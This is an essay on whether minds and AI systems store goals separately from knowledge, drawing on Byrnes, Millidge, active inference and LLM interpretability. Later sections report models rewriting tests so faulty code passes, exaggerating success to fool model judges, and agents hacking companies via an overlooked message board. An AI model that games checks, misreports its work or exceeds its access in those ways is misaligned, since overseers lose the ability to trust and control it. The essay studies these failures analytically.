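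*The heritability of human values* objects to Turner's view using behaviour genetics, the study of how far genetic differences explain differences between people. This evidence doesn't settle how much of our values is innate, because values can run in families genetically without any gene referring to them. For example, a gene that made approval more rewarding would make people more devout in a religious town and perhaps more fashionable in a big city. One of Turner's readers suggested looking for a gene that changed only how people think about seeking power. Such a gene would be hard for Turner, Byrnes or Millidge to explain, as would one that only made parents worry more about safety at school. A gene that made every crying child harder to ignore would fit all three views.

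## Does the brain have a goal slot?

Genes, learning and other people all shape what an adult wants. The brain might still store those goals in one place, where a surgeon could in principle replace them with others. In some arguments about AI, people treat minds as if they worked this way, and critics reply that we shouldn't expect minds like that.

### The slot and the engine

In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, Carlsmith calls a mind clean if its goal slot is separate from its goal-pursuing engine, which includes the world model and the ability to work out how to achieve a goal. In a messy mind, behaviour comes from a tangle of impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

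Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how cleanly future AIs will separate their goals from the machinery that pursues them, and he suspects that humans are somewhere between clean and messy. People often do a decent job at an unfamiliar task the first time they try it, which suggests a general engine for pursuing goals. But they may also not want a cookie until they walk past the jar and find themselves reaching for one.

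Carlsmith uses an example to show how values and skills can mix. Two equally able people apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves doing the farm's tasks efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him gentler when he has to push animals into cages. Carlsmith admits that many people work well for purely practical reasons, including spies in governments they despise.

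In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue that training won't produce goal slots, for two reasons. First, engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by joining modules they trained separately. Second, talk of goals only summarises behaviour, so a goal isn't the kind of thing that could occupy a slot.

The argument about cost comes from Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive*. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Millidge distinguishes independence in design, where someone could build an intelligent system for any goal, from independence at runtime, where one finished system could switch to any other goal while operating.

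A system with a separate world model, planner and reward function would be independent at runtime, because it would work out every plan afresh. But this takes enormous amounts of computation, so most systems store the results of past planning as values and habits, which may be useless for a different goal. They can also save effort by learning only what matters for their own goal, as MuZero does with chess. A fully flexible system would have to learn whatever might matter for any goal. Millidge concludes that full independence is neither the default nor an ideal, and that both humans and neural networks are only partly modular.

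One reader pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so an argument about computing requirements doesn't refute it. Millidge agreed that he needed a better name for his subject and suggested "well factoredness".

### Four tests

The idea of a goal slot combines several claims, and a system could satisfy some of them without the others:

- Separate storage: one part of the system holds what it pursues, and another holds what it knows.
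- Readable content: someone who examined only the part that holds the goals could tell what the system pursues.
- Exchange without loss: new content would immediately redirect all of the system's competence and damage none of it.
- Explanatory priority: the content causes the behaviour, and isn't just an observer's summary of it.

A household thermostat passes all four tests. Its dial is separate from the heater, shows the set temperature, can be turned without harming anything, and controls when the heater runs.

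*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes two ways researchers attribute goals to a system. Some attribute mental states such as intentions wherever this helps to predict behaviour, while others look for goals as distinct states inside the system. Only goals of the second kind could be in a goal slot.

### Storage and readability

The brain stores innate drives, at least, fairly separately from knowledge. The neurons that make a mouse hungry or eager for company are in the hypothalamus, and they don't store knowledge about levers or cagemates. The separation isn't perfect, since part of the smell cortex seems to contain innate reactions, and the brainstem contains many reflexes, like swallowing, that aren't goals.

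Explicit goals fit the idea of a separate goal slot much less well. When a person wants to get out of debt, the neurons that represent debt also help them understand a bank statement, so nobody could remove the content of the wish without also removing knowledge.

The same difference affects how easily goals can be read from the brain. Suppose a neuroscientist had a complete map of one person's hypothalamus and brainstem and knew what every neuron there responds to. She could work out that this person seeks salt when short of it, but she would find nothing about debt. Adding a map of the Thought Assessors wouldn't be enough either. It would show how strongly each cortical neuron affects each prediction, but not what each neuron represents. To find out which neurons represent debt, she would have to study the cortex.

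Even an innate drive may not have precise content. Belrose and Pope discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. The frog could be aiming at flies or at small black dots, and where most black dots are flies, natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope think it is a problem for the idea that goals have precise content.

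The mouse circuit that detects expanding dark shapes raises the same puzzle, because it could be about birds or about dark shapes. The neuroscientist can predict what the mouse will do in a new situation without settling which. She could see from the wiring that dark shapes trigger the circuit, and predict that the mouse will also run from a falling hat.

### A squirrel's Steering Subsystem

To test whether a Steering Subsystem can be exchanged, suppose that surgeons replace an adult accountant's with a squirrel's overnight. She keeps her human circuits for staying alive and moving, because losing the brainstem's control of her heart and lungs would kill her. The surgeons replace only the innate drives, emotional reactions and training signals. They connect each fibre from her Thought Assessors to the closest equivalent in the squirrel's circuits, if there is one. No experiment has come close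 to this, so we can only ask what Byrnes's model implies.

Some of her reactions would change at once. If a squirrel's superior colliculus responds to expanding dark shapes as a mouse's does, she might bolt when a pigeon flew over. She might also find a bowl of nuts irresistible the first time she saw it. She knows how nuts taste, so an Assessor can predict the taste, and the squirrel's circuits could respond by overriding her old, milder valence. Byrnes explains in the same way why the salt-craving rats approached a lever they had always avoided. She would understand praise from her manager, but she would have no innate response to it unless squirrels have something like a drive for approval.

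Much of her morning would still be normal. Her cortex is the same, so she could still speak and would still know tax law. She would also still want to get out of debt. Nothing in the squirrel's circuits concerns debt, so they would presumably defer to the valence she had already learned.

Other changes would require relearning. Suppose the thought of earning praise starts with a valence of 0.8 but now leads to an innate response of 0, while the thought of burying nuts starts at 0 and leads to a response of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, six experiences of each would lower the valence of earning praise to 0.8 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.43 and raise that of burying nuts to 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47. She would then begin to use her human intelligence to serve the new drive. For example, she could order hazelnuts in bulk and rent a field to bury them in. Storing them in a freezer would be more sensible, but it would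 give her no innate reward if that reward depends on the feel of a nut and loose soil.

Some things would break, because her Assessors learned to predict human signals and a squirrel's circuits may use those predictions differently or not at all. A fibre that used to carry a prediction of crying might now lead to a circuit for alarm calls, so that a sad film made her shriek. The Assessors could correct themselves only where the squirrel's circuits sent back a usable signal to learn from.

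The accountant's work would probably suffer as well. If Byrnes is right about approval, pride helps people persist with tedious jobs. Without it, she would know how to complete a tax return but might keep dropping the thought of doing so. Like Bob on the factory farm, she would have the skills but perform badly because of what she cares about.

So the brain fails the exchange test when the new drives are foreign to it, but it does much better with drives it already has. When researchers stimulate a well-fed mouse's hunger neurons, the mouse soon uses what it knows to get food. The change doesn't disrupt its behavior, because its learned predictors have already handled hunger. The brain therefore has something like a switch with a fixed set of positions, which is more limited than a slot that could take any drive.

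People can also accept almost any task from someone else. If the accountant's manager had asked her before the operation to plan a conference, she could have started that afternoon. This ability looks more like a goal slot than anything in the hypothalamus does. But she would plan the conference because of goals she already had, such as keeping her job, so the request would give her a new way to pursue those goals without replacing them.

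### Goals in design and at runtime

The result might be very different if the surgeons operated on an embryo. A human cortex that received a squirrel's signals from the start would never have learned to expect any others, so it might produce an extremely clever squirrel.

In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series, Byrnes says that a learner probably needs certain innate drives to become generally intelligent. His main candidate is curiosity. An adult could perhaps do without it, having learned that looking for information is useful, but a beginner hasn't learned this yet. He also suggests a drive to pay attention to people and speech, since a curious learner might otherwise spend its life studying the shapes of clouds. A child with a squirrel's drives might therefore never become generally intelligent, or even learn to talk.

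Byrnes doesn't think social instincts like compassion are necessary for intelligence. He says he has known a couple of "high-functioning sociopaths" very well, and that they understood the world and could carry out elaborate plans. He also thinks that social drives differ widely among autistic people, people with schizophrenia and the patient SM, although all have general intelligence. He expects programmers could give a brain-like AI drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a bank balance, but he says nobody knows how to write a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants.

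The brain therefore comes close to meeting Millidge's condition of independence in design. The same kind of learning system can work with many sets of drives, though some drives seem necessary for intelligence and others may be impossible to specify. The evidence is limited because species with different drives also have different cortices, and nobody has swapped one without the other.

The adult brain does not meet the runtime condition, except that it can switch among its existing drives. Millidge's argument about effort helps explain why. The accountant's learned valences and habits save her from working out from first principles why she should open her post, but they save effort only because her drives normally stay the same.

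### Cause or summary

Belrose and Pope would say that asking about a slot assumes too much. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, a system learns many responses to particular situations, and an observer may find it convenient to describe the whole pattern as the pursuit of a goal. The system might even describe itself this way, but the behaviour comes first. The opposing view, which they call goal realism, is that goals explain behaviour at a more basic level.

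The experiments on hunger neurons fit goal realism better, because activity in the hypothalamus caused the stimulated mice to eat and press levers. An observer could summarise that behaviour with the word "hunger", but the summary didn't cause it.

In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation. They take this as a sign, though not a proof, that behaviour is more fundamental than goals. But a fault in a car's brakes must also change how the car would behave in some situation, and the fault still causes the crash.

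Their better argument is about a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation and a second program picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system has an explicit objective, but its behavior also depends on which plans the language model proposes. If the second program could choose from an enormous number of plans, it might pick one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Such a plan would exploit errors in the rating, and nobody would call it a creative way to avoid lawsuits.

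Byrnes's loop is similar in that the cortex proposes thoughts and valence selects among them. Two people with the same drives can therefore behave quite differently because different thoughts occur to them. But the hospital's rating program gets no feedback on how its plans turned out, whereas the brain's Steering Subsystem corrects the Assessors when something they rated highly turns out badly. An innate drive should therefore have more lasting control over behaviour than the hospital's objective does.

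Explicit goals only partly pass this test. Byrnes wanted another slice of prinsesstårta because he had eaten one, so the behaviour came before the goal. But once he had the goal, it could cause new behaviour, such as phoning a bakery he had never visited.

### Preferences as predictions

Some theories deny that the brain stores goals separately. The best known is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. It describes the brain as a generative model, one that predicts what the senses will detect. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it will not be hungry. In *The anatomy of choice* (2014), Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues write that "goals become prior beliefs".

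One argument for the theory is that explaining behaviour by reward is circular. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* points out that psychologists define reward as whatever reinforces behaviour, so reward can't also explain why the behaviour occurs. The paper proposes that animals survive by avoiding states that are unusual for their kind, and that evolution explains which states they expect. This objection is weaker against Byrnes, who identifies reward with signals from particular circuits that researchers can find and stimulate.

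An active inference agent chooses between plans by estimating the expected free energy, G, of each plan π:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Ambiguity is how unclear the agent's observations would be, and novelty is how much it expects to learn. Risk measures how far the outcomes it predicts are from the ones it prefers:

risk = Σ Q(s|π) · ln( Q(s|π) / P*(s) )

The sum covers every possible state s. Q(s|π) is the probability of that state if the agent follows plan π, and P*(s) is the probability that the agent's preferences assign to it.

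Consider an agent that controls a heater and prefers a warm room, so that P* is 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold. It predicts an 80% chance of warmth with the heater on and a 20% chance with it off. It can see the temperature and already knows how the heater works, so ambiguity and novelty are zero. The risk of each plan is

on: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04

off: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36

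The agent favours the plan with the lower G, so it will probably turn the heater on. The calculation has no term labelled "reward". P* is a probability distribution like Q, and the theory treats both as the agent's expectations.

But if someone swaps the two numbers in P*, the two risks also swap and the agent leaves the heater off. Its beliefs about the heater haven't changed, so this agent has a goal slot. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) confirms that the preferences are usually a separate distribution that the designer has to specify in advance, and describes choosing it as effectively designing a reward function.

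Simulations by Torresan and colleagues also illustrate the downside Millidge described. They trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some agents had a preferred square for every step, and others had only the final square as their goal. The agents with strong step-by-step preferences all succeeded from the eighth attempt onward, but they kept to one route and learned less about where other moves led. Agents with only the final goal failed more often but eventually found all six shortest routes. The researchers didn't change the goal after training, but if they had, the agents with step-by-step preferences would probably have known less about how to reach the new one.

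Other versions of active inference do combine goals with knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston and two colleagues describe rewards as merely sensory states that an agent visits often. They say that exposing an agent to a new environment is enough to change its behavior, because it will form new expectations there. A brain that worked this way would have no separate store of goals.

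In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object that a single state can't be both a belief and a desire at once. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent both that their hand is by their side and that they want it on the mug. Defenders of active inference reply that the brain temporarily gives a lot of weight to the prediction "my hand is on the mug" and little to the senses that contradict it. But people watch their hands as they reach, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues also cite people with addictions, who can feel compelled to take a drug they expect not to enjoy.

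*Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) reviews the replies to such objections. One reply is that some predictions, called "first priors", are innate, reflect the body's needs and take priority over others. This would explain why a hungry animal eats instead of concluding that hunger is its normal state. But this reply also distinguishes innate expectations, which stay fixed when experience contradicts them, from learned ones, which change. That is quite close to Byrnes's division between innate drives and learned knowledge.

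Byrnes argues against the theory in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He agrees that the cortex makes predictions, but objects to using the word "prediction" for goals too. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal coil moves as the room cools and switches on the heater. The thermostat makes no forecast as a weather computer does, though one can say that it "predicts" a steady temperature. Thinking of it as a feedback controller makes it much easier to work out what happens when the coil gets sticky, or when the heater can come on only once an hour.

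He also argues that correcting predictions and choosing actions require different learning methods. When a prediction about the world fails, a person can observe what the right prediction would have been, but when an action fails, they can't observe which action would have worked. People can also want something without expecting it, or the reverse.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that perception and action are so closely connected that researchers should study them as one system as well as separately. It adds that active inference mathematically includes a form of reinforcement learning as a special case. Both points may be right, but they don't show that goals and knowledge are stored in the same place, since one equation can describe two separate parts.

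A variation on the salt experiment could help decide between the theories. Researchers could teach rats that one lever brings salt water a quarter of the time and another three quarters of the time, and find neurons whose activity tracks those probabilities. They could then make the rats crave salt. If wanting salt is the same as predicting it more strongly, the craving should make these neurons respond as if salt had become more likely. If Byrnes is right, the neurons should keep tracking the true probabilities while the levers become attractive. The original experiment already counts against the simplest version of active inference, because the rats moved away from the lever even though they had learned to expect salt after it.

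Dopamine could provide another test. On the usual view, which suits Byrnes's model, bursts of dopamine carry the errors that train learned values. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015), in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, propose instead that dopamine reflects how confident the brain is in its possible actions. In their simulations, removing dopamine worsened performance but did not prevent learning. Researchers could train animals while their dopamine neurons are silenced, then reactivate the neurons and see whether the animals immediately choose well, which would favour active inference, or have to start learning again, which would favour the usual view. The reward would have to be several steps away from the choice, because in Byrnes's model the cortex can also learn, without reward, to predict what is about to happen, and innate circuits can respond to that prediction.

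### Shared circuits

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa objects to the separation for anatomical reasons. In his book *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, he argues, much as Steffen and colleagues do, that cognition and emotion share the same networks. *The embodied brain* uses the example of the hypothalamus, which in primates sends fibres to every major division of the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the frontal lobe) and receives fibres from several of them. Pessoa calls the hypothalamus a "connectivity hub".

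These connections affect how well people think. *The neurobiology of emotion–cognition interactions*, a 2015 review by Okon-Singer, Hendler, Pessoa and colleagues, reports that stress and anxiety influence attention, working memory and self-control, often after the stressful event is over. The influence also goes the other way. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, the prefrontal cortex can strengthen or weaken the amygdala's responses, depending on the context.

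This is good evidence against the idea that goals could be replaced without changing how a person reasons. If anxiety changes working memory, the accountant's new Steering Subsystem would directly affect her reasoning, as well as what she reasons about. It is weaker evidence against separate storage, because two systems can communicate constantly and still store information separately. Byrnes's loop also requires extensive communication between the cortex and the hypothalamus.

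*Neural Field Continuum Limits and the Structure–Function Partitioning of Cognitive–Emotional Brain Networks* accepts Pessoa's general picture but argues that he says little about how to measure what such networks do. An experiment could make the disagreement measurable by teaching mice a maze with food in one arm and water in another, then stimulating their hunger neurons and recording from the cortex and hippocampus. If the mice headed for the food while their neurons predicted the contents of both arms as accurately as before, the drive would have changed without changing the knowledge. If the neurons' predictions about the water became less accurate, hunger would be changing part of what the mice know, which would support Pessoa's view.

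## What the human case shows about trained networks

Whether the brain keeps goals apart from knowledge matters to AI safety because of an argument that uses people as evidence about artificial networks. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans can know values without caring about them.
2. The human brain has no separate goal module.
3. So a system without a goal module can know values without caring about them.

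The human case is meant to show that a network could thoroughly learn what people value and still have a different aim, even without a separate goal module. This responds to the reassuring idea that if training shapes a network as a whole and creates no such module, as Belrose and Pope expect, a network that has learned human values thoroughly may have nowhere to keep a different aim.

The conclusion follows from the premises, provided "goal module" means the same thing throughout. One human who understood fairness but was indifferent to it would show only that a network could understand fairness without being moved by it, not how common such networks are.

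The safer premise is that humans can know values without caring about them, which doesn't depend on the disputed experiments with psychopaths. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes imagines seeing Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get it, but won't want to join the queue because of this unless they already like ice cream. Hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets want in order to kill them.

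### Does the Steering Subsystem refute the argument?

One objection is that the brain does have a goal module. Chen and Macosko write that the Learning Subsystem provides competence while "the steering subsystem provides the goal". On this view, James Fallon, who treats following the rules of decency as a game, knows what fairness requires because his cortex learned it, but it doesn't move him because his innate social drives are weak. If a network has no separate source of drives, it can't have a weak one, so Fallon's case is not evidence about it.

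Defenders of the argument can reply that the Steering Subsystem doesn't contain a value like fairness. It receives only the Thought Assessors' predictions of its own signals, so a person's concern for fairness depends on learned connections mixed in with everything else the person has learned.

"Goal module" means different things in the objection and the reply. The brain has a separate source of motivation, so if that is what the term means, the argument fails as it stands. The argument works if the term means a separate store for values such as fairness, which the brain lacks. But its conclusion then covers only systems without such a store, and those systems might still need a separate source of reward before knowing about something could be separate from caring about it. We have to look at what separated knowing from caring in each example to find out what the human case shows about a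 network.

### Which human cases carry over

| Example | What separates knowing from caring, if Byrnes is right | What a network would need |
|---|---|---|
| EVR loses his concern for others after surgery | Damage to the links between learned concepts and choices | Knowledge that doesn't affect its choices |
| Fallon feels little for his family | Weak innate social drives | A training signal that doesn't reward caring about people |
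| A hunter understands a deer's fear | Predicting what others want isn't rewarding in itself | Separate learning for predictions and actions |
| Salt-craving rats approach a lever they used to avoid | Innate circuits respond to the state of the body | A source of reward that stays active after training |

EVR's case applies most easily to trained networks. He lost his concern but kept his knowledge, without any damage to the innate source of reward. The same could happen in a network under either meaning of "goal module", since a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. However, EVR's loss followed an injury, so his case doesn't show that ordinary learning would produce knowledge without concern.

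Fallon's case does need a source of reward, though in a network it wouldn't have to be innate. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a network to win negotiations. It may learn what the other side considers fair because this helps it win, without ever being rewarded for fairness. If the reward function counts as this network's goal module, then most trained networks have had one, and humans are a reasonable comparison after all. If a signal that acts only during training doesn't count, the brain differs from a network only in what the Steering Subsystem does from moment to moment.

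The rats' change in preference depends on that kind of moment-to-moment control. A network could change in a similar way only if part of it kept evaluating outcomes after training.

### What happens to the training signal

Language models have no steering subsystem. During pretraining, a model processes enormous amounts of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. The training program uses the loss to adjust the model's weights, and later stages of training use rewards in much the same way.

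Users of a trained language model run only its weights, which don't have to calculate the loss or reward. Reversing the sign of either after training would therefore not change the model's behavior. Reversing AlphaZero's scoring rule would change how it plays near checkmate, because its search still applies the rule there. A person differs even more from a language model, because the Steering Subsystem corrects learned values throughout life, whereas the model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again.

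Chen and Macosko think this reveals a gap in the design of language models. Engineers scale up something like the Learning Subsystem, then add human preferences at the end by training the model on people's judgements of its answers. Evolution instead gave animals many opposing drives that limit one another. Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, may be hard because language models lack a rich built-in objective of this kind.

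Chen and Macosko are right that the objective, −ln p, is simple. But the text the model predicts is full of information about what people value, so a simple objective can still produce complicated and often decent behaviour. A rich objective also doesn't guarantee a good result. Chen and Macosko describe how sugar and social media exploit innate human drives, and Fallon is another example, since he presumably has nearly all the usual drives. What the objective rewards matters at least as much as how many parts it has.

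### Imitation without wanting to imitate

Byrnes thinks that language models get their human-like behaviour by a route that doesn't exist in brains, which *Foom & Doom 2* calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the next letter in the training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context. A person who predicts what a friend will say is predicting sounds, but speaking requires commands to the mouth and throat, and there is no simple way to turn the predicted sounds into those commands. Byrnes says people imitate each other because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and lose interest if a person they despise starts too.

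If Byrnes is right, the hunter is a poor guide to a model that has had only pretraining, because a hunter can predict a deer without acting like one. For this model, learning what people write is the same as learning to write it. It can produce kind words because people often write them, even though it has no innate sympathy and was never rewarded for kindness.

Yet such a model has also learned how unkind people write. It should produce dishonest offers when asked to continue a story about a swindler, and in another context it could correctly explain what an honest offer would be. This is arguably knowing without caring, and it needs neither a goal module nor a source of reward, so it supports the argument's conclusion more directly than any human case does. But "caring" may not apply to a system that takes on whatever character fits the text.

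The comparison changes again if later training gives the model more stable aims. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), which he published in July, Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning still contributes much less than imitation to what language models can do. He measures the contribution of a stage of training by how much it raises the probability of success:

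bits = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before)

In his invented example, an untrained model would solve a problem with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, a gain of about 322 bits, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, a gain of about 10 bits. He stresses that the last 10 bits matter enormously in practice because they turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

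Byrnes also has some evidence. Models that write out their reasoning still use mostly readable language, although he would expect reinforcement learning to make it drift away from ordinary language. He also cites experiments in which models without reinforcement learning could solve the same problems as models with it, given around 1,000 attempts. But he warns that these experiments used older, openly available models, and another study reports problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning.

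Even if his estimate is right, it doesn't show where a model's goals come from. One reader pointed out that most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while goals may take very little information to specify. Reversing a goal takes one bit. Byrnes called the reader's overall position very reasonable but added that pretraining can supply goals too. A model that has learned to continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat will act on such plans once it can use tools.

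He expects reinforcement learning to dilute whatever niceness a model gets from imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards success by any available means, and a model that behaves well only when that earns reward can score as highly as one that always behaves well. He doesn't know how fast the niceness would be diluted.

### Four kinds of misalignment

In August 2026 Byrnes proposed that each way of training a language model leads to its own kind of bad behaviour. *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) contains this classification:

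| What training favours | Typical failure | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, mostly by humans | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Approval from people | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o praised users excessively |
| Passing an automatic check | Satisfying the letter of a task by any means | OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face |
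| Approval from another language model | Lies and tricks that fool the judge | Models exaggerate their success on hard tasks |

He says he doesn't use language models heavily and relies on other people's reports. He is classifying behaviour, not any deeper motives behind it. The boundaries between the categories are debatable. One reader argued that the last three are the same failure, in which a model learns to please an imperfect grader. Another objected that imitation can't explain why the Bing chatbot was so much stranger than other models of its time.

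The last three rows make language models look more like Fallon. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model instead rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes. If the model can also correctly state what the programmer wanted, it knows the programmer's wish but doesn't act on it. Training that rewarded the model only for passing tests could produce this combination, just as weak social drives could in a person. The reward function would no longer be present when the model misbehaved, but its effects would remain in the weights.

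Byrnes notes that companies now train models with both automatic checks and judgements by other models. He expects such a model to work out which kind of test it seems to be facing, then cheat by exploiting what an automatic check literally measures or by deceiving a model that judges it. This behaviour doesn't look like the result of a single set of goals in one place.

A reader's account of the Hugging Face incident suggests that goals can also be stored outside a network. According to this reader, the agents used a message board that OpenAI overlooked for two and a half months, and messages there turned the short-term aim of solving a task into a lasting plan to hack into OpenAI for the solution. If the account is accurate, part of the plan was in writing that someone could have read or replaced. That is closer to a goal slot than anything researchers have found in the weights, although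 the agents' readiness to act on the messages still came from training.

### Are language models generally intelligent?

Byrnes regards all this as a poor guide to the AI that worries him most, because he doesn't think language models are generally intelligent. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, from January 2026, he asked whether an AI could, with no human help, found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue. He judged that the models of the time fell "wildly, comically short".

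A month later, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he replied to a reader with a harder test, in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Human societies invented language, science and industry without outside help, and he thinks language models as we know them could do nothing similar. By July he was saying they will never manage a certain kind of "figuring things out", though he didn't defend this opinion and found it hard to turn into predictions.

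In a *Nature* commentary reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They and Byrnes are partly using different standards. A system could match an expert on most questions and still be unable to run a company for years.

AI has advanced a great deal since Byrnes made these judgements. By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July, Byrnes had played down earlier mathematical results, saying that experts could understand them quickly using concepts they already had. The later proofs are much bigger achievements, so his claim of a permanent limit now looks weaker. It would look weaker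 still if mathematicians had to spend years learning new concepts from an AI before they could follow its work. The proofs don't show whether AI could pass the company test, which requires acting independently for years.

The outcome also affects how useful the comparison with people is. If reinforcement learning is what takes models beyond human knowledge, reward has more influence over what they do, and Byrnes's reasoning implies that they will behave less like the people they imitated. They would then acquire goals more as a brain does, but without a Steering Subsystem that stays active afterwards.

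### Value neurons in language models

A network could still have built its own goal module during training. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for something like this in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict whether a model would solve a problem correctly from the model's internal activity as it worked. The probe did about as well with fewer than 1% of the model's neurons as with all of them. The researchers call these few "value neurons" because they carry an estimate of future success, much like AlphaZero's value function.

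They then set the activity of the top 1% of these neurons to zero in one early layer of a model with seven billion weights. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. When the same number of random neurons in that layer were silenced instead, the score was 77.0%. Silencing the value neurons had a smaller effect on two tests of factual recall, where the scores went from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%.

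This doesn't clearly separate something like motivation from knowledge, because a mathematical solution can also take many more steps than a factual answer. If the damage made each step fail 1% of the time, a one-step answer would still succeed 99% of the time, but a 70-step solution would succeed only about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49). Xu and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that some of the neurons they silenced have unusually large activity and may matter for reasons unrelated to reward. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

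They also found "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the expected outcome. For each paragraph of a solution, the researchers calculated

δ = γV(after) − V(before),

where V is the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that point and γ is a discount factor. They estimated V by having the model finish the solution many times. If γ is 1 and a paragraph raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, δ is 0.5. In their examples, one such neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dropped when it made a logical error.

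These neurons have at most partly separate storage by the earlier tests for a goal slot. Reading them lets researchers estimate how well the model is doing, but not what it is trying to do. Silencing them makes the model less competent without redirecting it. To show that their contents can be exchanged, researchers would have to change the neurons so that the model used its full mathematical ability to pursue a different goal, such as producing answers that are wrong but convincing. The experiments suggest that the neurons affect behaviour, but not that they do so by representing a goal.

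The value neurons are therefore more like a Thought Assessor than the hypothalamus, but after training, a language model has no Steering Subsystem to correct the neurons' predictions. "Value" here means expected success on a problem, so finding these neurons doesn't show whether a model cares about fairness.

### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed building the separation in from the start. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design with six modules. One estimates the current state of the world, and a learned world model predicts the results of possible actions. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory records what happens, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task. The sixth, a cost module, measures the agent's discomfort as a single number.

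LeCun's cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent, and LeCun says that basic drives belong there. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost and the critic correspond to a reward function and a value function, except that the agent tries to minimize them. Slides by LeCun (2022) show several intrinsic costs side by side, much like a collection of innate drives.

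LeCun's design deliberately returns to a two-part structure, with learned knowledge in one part and fixed drives in the other. In Asterisk, Marblestone notes that it overlaps substantially with Byrnes's view of the brain and differs from how companies train language models. Unlike a language model's loss, LeCun's intrinsic cost would continue to operate in the finished agent.

Suppose a robot can take a short route past a hot stove or a longer one around it. Its world model predicts 3 units of damage and 1 unit of energy use for the short route, and 0 and 2 for the long one. If the costs add up, the totals are 4 and 2, so the robot takes the long route. If an engineer deletes the cost of damage, the totals become 1 and 2, and the robot takes the short route without relearning anything about stoves. For choices like this one, the cost module is close to being a goal slot. Over longer periods,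 the robot would also rely on the critic, which would keep predicting the old costs until it learned the new ones.

In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes says that programmers of a brain-like AI could put whatever they wanted into its "reward function slot", but that nobody knows what to put there to make the AI care whether people live or die. One difficulty is that a fixed rule can detect damage from a sensor but can't easily refer to a concept that the world model hasn't learned yet, for the same reason that genes can't attach dread to the concept of debt. Byrnes proposes Thought Assessors as the brain's solution to this problem.

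LeCun, by contrast, isn't concerned that AI will wipe out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI, and considers language models a dead end. He and Byrnes expect advanced AI to have a similar design, so their disagreement about the danger depends largely on whether anyone can write a suitable cost module.

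An agent of LeCun's design would have a goal module, and Fallon's case would apply to it directly. If nothing in its intrinsic cost made unfairness uncomfortable, its world model could still learn to predict exactly what people would consider unfair, but the agent would use those predictions only to reduce its own discomfort.
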